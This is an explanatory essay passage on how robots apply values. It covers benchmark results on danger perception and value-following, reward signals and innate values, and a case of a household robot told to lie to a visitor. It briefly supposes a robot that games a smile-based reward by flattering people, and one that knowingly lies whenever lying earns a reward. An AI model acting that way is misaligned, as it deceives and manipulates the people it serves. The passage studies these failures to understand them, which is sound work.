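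Very short constitutions, such as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, depend heavily on the model's existing understanding. The researchers found that longer constitutions, which leave less to the model, held up better when the model was compromised. But even a long rule is useful only if the robot can tell when it applies. A camera may show a robot that a bowl contains peanuts, but someone will usually have to tell it that a guest is allergic to them.

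*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with ASIMOV-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark that accompanied the constitutions. Its scenarios are based on hospital injury reports, with people's answers as the standard. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse at recognising risks in short generated videos. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

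The models also had trouble applying rules about a robot's own body to a picture. For example, a model might be told that the robot couldn't lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects it could safely lift. Depending on the model, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They were given the rule in text, so their difficulty was in connecting it to the picture.

These models are now more than a year old. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and reports that the part that reasons and plans is significantly better at following safety instructions and monitoring nearby people (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The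 announcement gives no scores.

Robots can have safeguards besides written rules. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a design in which simpler systems, such as collision avoidance, work alongside the model's reasoning. A robot can stop before it hits someone without having any concept of harm, but no comparable sensor can detect a broken promise.

### Applying values to what a camera sees

The ASIMOV benchmarks are mostly about injury. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) covers a wider range of values, including honesty, privacy and loyalty. Its benchmark has 8,707 computer-generated pictures of household scenes, each with several possible next actions for a robot. In one scene, a woman is crying in a hallway where someone has spilled water, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her.

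Each picture comes with a written description of the robot's task and what has happened so far, because a picture often doesn't show which value an action serves. Someone who turns off a light may be saving electricity or helping a baby outside the frame fall asleep.

Han and colleagues tested ten small vision-language models that robotics researchers use. Without instructions about which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. The team then told the models which value to prioritise. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

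Models failed partly because they did not recognise the value, but even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. Further training on the benchmark raised one model's accuracy in these cases from 18% to 78%, so the original model must have lacked practice in using the value to choose more than it lacked information about the scene. The trained model still needed the prompt to name a value, though.

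The benchmark compares models with random guessing rather than with people. Language models wrote the scenes and labelled the actions, though two of the researchers checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez et al., 2026) compared models directly with people, using real video. Its benchmark, NEST, has 1,208 clips of young children, mostly with adults, and about 14,000 questions. The questions test skills needed to recognise help or comfort, such as noticing what a child is looking at and how an adult responds, though they don't test values as such. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the public clips for people and for Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best overall score.

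| Questions about | People | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Age, place and main activity | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| What people look at and do | 92.4 | 73.7 |
| How people react to each other, and why | 86.5 | 65.8 |
| Overall | 87.5 | 76.0 |

The model was better than people at describing the setting but much worse at following the interaction. It had particular trouble predicting how someone would respond to an action, getting 58.3% correct compared with 94.0% for people. A robot that can't predict how a child will respond to an offered toy will also find it hard to judge whether the offer helped.

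The researchers also varied the models' input. Removing the video lowered performance by an average of 32%, and replacing it with a transcript of the speech lowered it by 28%. Adding sound to the video improved performance by only 1%. The models evidently used what they saw rather than just guessing from the questions.

The people who wrote the correct answers watched the clips without sound, so by design every question could be answered from silent video. A question about whether a mother kept her promise could never have appeared. The result therefore doesn't show that speech matters little for understanding children. A similar test for values would need to compare people's judgements of clips played with sound and clips played without it.

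### What a reward signal can detect

An agent that follows a value only when somebody names it doesn't hold that value. Reinforcement learning might give the agent a more lasting motive, since rewards strengthen whatever led to them. But something has to determine when to give the reward. In a robot that learns by itself, that may be a simple program connected to its sensors.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever its camera detects a smile. It can earn rewards by carrying someone's shopping or by flattering them, and the reward program can't distinguish between them. The robot might still come to value helping if helping was what usually produced smiles during training and the robot already had some concept of help. If flattery worked just as well, the rewards wouldn't favour helping.

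Evolution seems to have faced a similar problem. In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the human genome can't directly make people care about abstract things. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn concepts such as honesty during their lives, and the brain patterns that represent these concepts depend on what each person has experienced.
2. The genome is fixed before any of this learning, so it can't specify which pattern will come to represent honesty.
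3. A built-in circuit that detected honesty from raw sights and sounds would be far too complicated for the genome to specify.
4. So the genome can influence whether people value honesty only indirectly, through simple built-in reactions and ways of learning.

This is compatible with twin studies, which suggest that genes explain some of the differences in people's values, because genes could act indirectly. For example, a child born more fearful may react more strongly to an angry parent and become more careful about lying, without having any gene for honesty.

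A better objection is that simple detectors can achieve a lot in the right surroundings. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, so it needs no inborn concept of a mother. Similarly, a built-in reaction to crying could help a child learn to care about people in distress. This fits Turner's conclusion, but it makes the limit on the genome less serious for values with reliable outward signs. Harm often has such signs, but a successful lie has almost none when told.

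Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, has asked how inborn social reactions could respond to learned thoughts. Suppose Maya feels envious when she hears that a colleague got the promotion she wanted. Her inborn circuits can't decode the sentence, and they aren't wired in advance to recognize which patterns in the rest of her brain mean "colleague" or "promotion". Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, but unlike Harnad, he is asking how one part of a brain could use what another part has learned.

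Byrnes suggests empathy could be part of the answer. When Maya thinks about her colleague's delight, she may briefly feel a faint version of it. Her inborn circuits already process delight, so they can detect this feeling without understanding the thought that caused it. They could then respond with envy, or with sympathy if the faint feeling were pain. This hypothesis still doesn't explain how the circuits distinguish feelings Maya has on someone else's behalf from feelings about her own situation.

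It also explains compassion more easily than honesty. A person who has just believed a lie may be happy, so a liar who empathises with him may feel nothing unpleasant. To be put off lying, the liar would have to imagine how hurt the other person would be if he found out, or how other people would disapprove. Someone could learn to value honesty this way, but only by thinking about other people's beliefs and about events that might never happen.

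Turner's argument applies less strictly to AI because developers can examine a trained model, whereas the genome can't examine a brain after it has learned. Chlapanis and colleagues have already found and amplified features related to inner states in small models. Developers could also use a language model instead of a smile detector to decide when to give rewards. But the reward would then rely on what the language model had learned from text, and a person could still deceive the model about what had happened.

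### A robot asked to lie

Ruth tells her household robot, "If Colin comes round, say I'm out." An hour later Colin rings the bell while Ruth is sitting in the kitchen. Under the household norms that Han and colleagues use, telling Colin she is out would follow her command and protect her privacy but break the norm of telling the truth.

The robot can see that Ruth is in the kitchen and, if it has seen Colin before, that he is the man at the door. It may also see that Ruth went pale when the bell rang. If Ruth has slipped out of the back door since giving the order, "She's out" is true, but the robot can find that out only by checking.

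The robot can reason about minds to work out that Colin doesn't know where Ruth is, will probably believe what it says, and will leave with a false belief if it says she is out. It also has to work out why Ruth made the request. She may be tired of Colin's long visits, or afraid of him.

Language supplies the request and the meaning of the robot's answer. It can also supply facts that no camera in the house could record, such as a court order telling Colin to stay away. The robot can also learn from language that some people consider a small social lie like this one harmless, while others would want it to refuse.

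| What the robot lacks | Failure to expect |
|---|---|
| Perception | It says Ruth is out without knowing whether this is true, or says it to the wrong visitor |
| Inference about minds | It says "Ruth told me to say she's out", which obeys the words of the order and defeats its purpose |
| Language | It learns at best that certain sounds make visitors leave, with no idea that they can be true or false |
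| Any commitment to honesty | It recognises the lie and tells it anyway whenever that earns a reward |

How the robot acquires its values also affects what it does. If it had learned only from watching the family, and they often hid from salespeople, it might treat lying to visitors as normal. A constitution with the rules "tell the truth" and "follow the owner's commands" would leave the robot stuck when they conflicted, unless one rule had priority.

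The robot could avoid lying by telling Colin, "I don't give out information about who is at home." But if it said this only when Ruth was in and otherwise said "She's out", Colin would soon learn what the refusal meant. To protect her privacy without deceiving him, it would have to give the same answer whether or not she was in.
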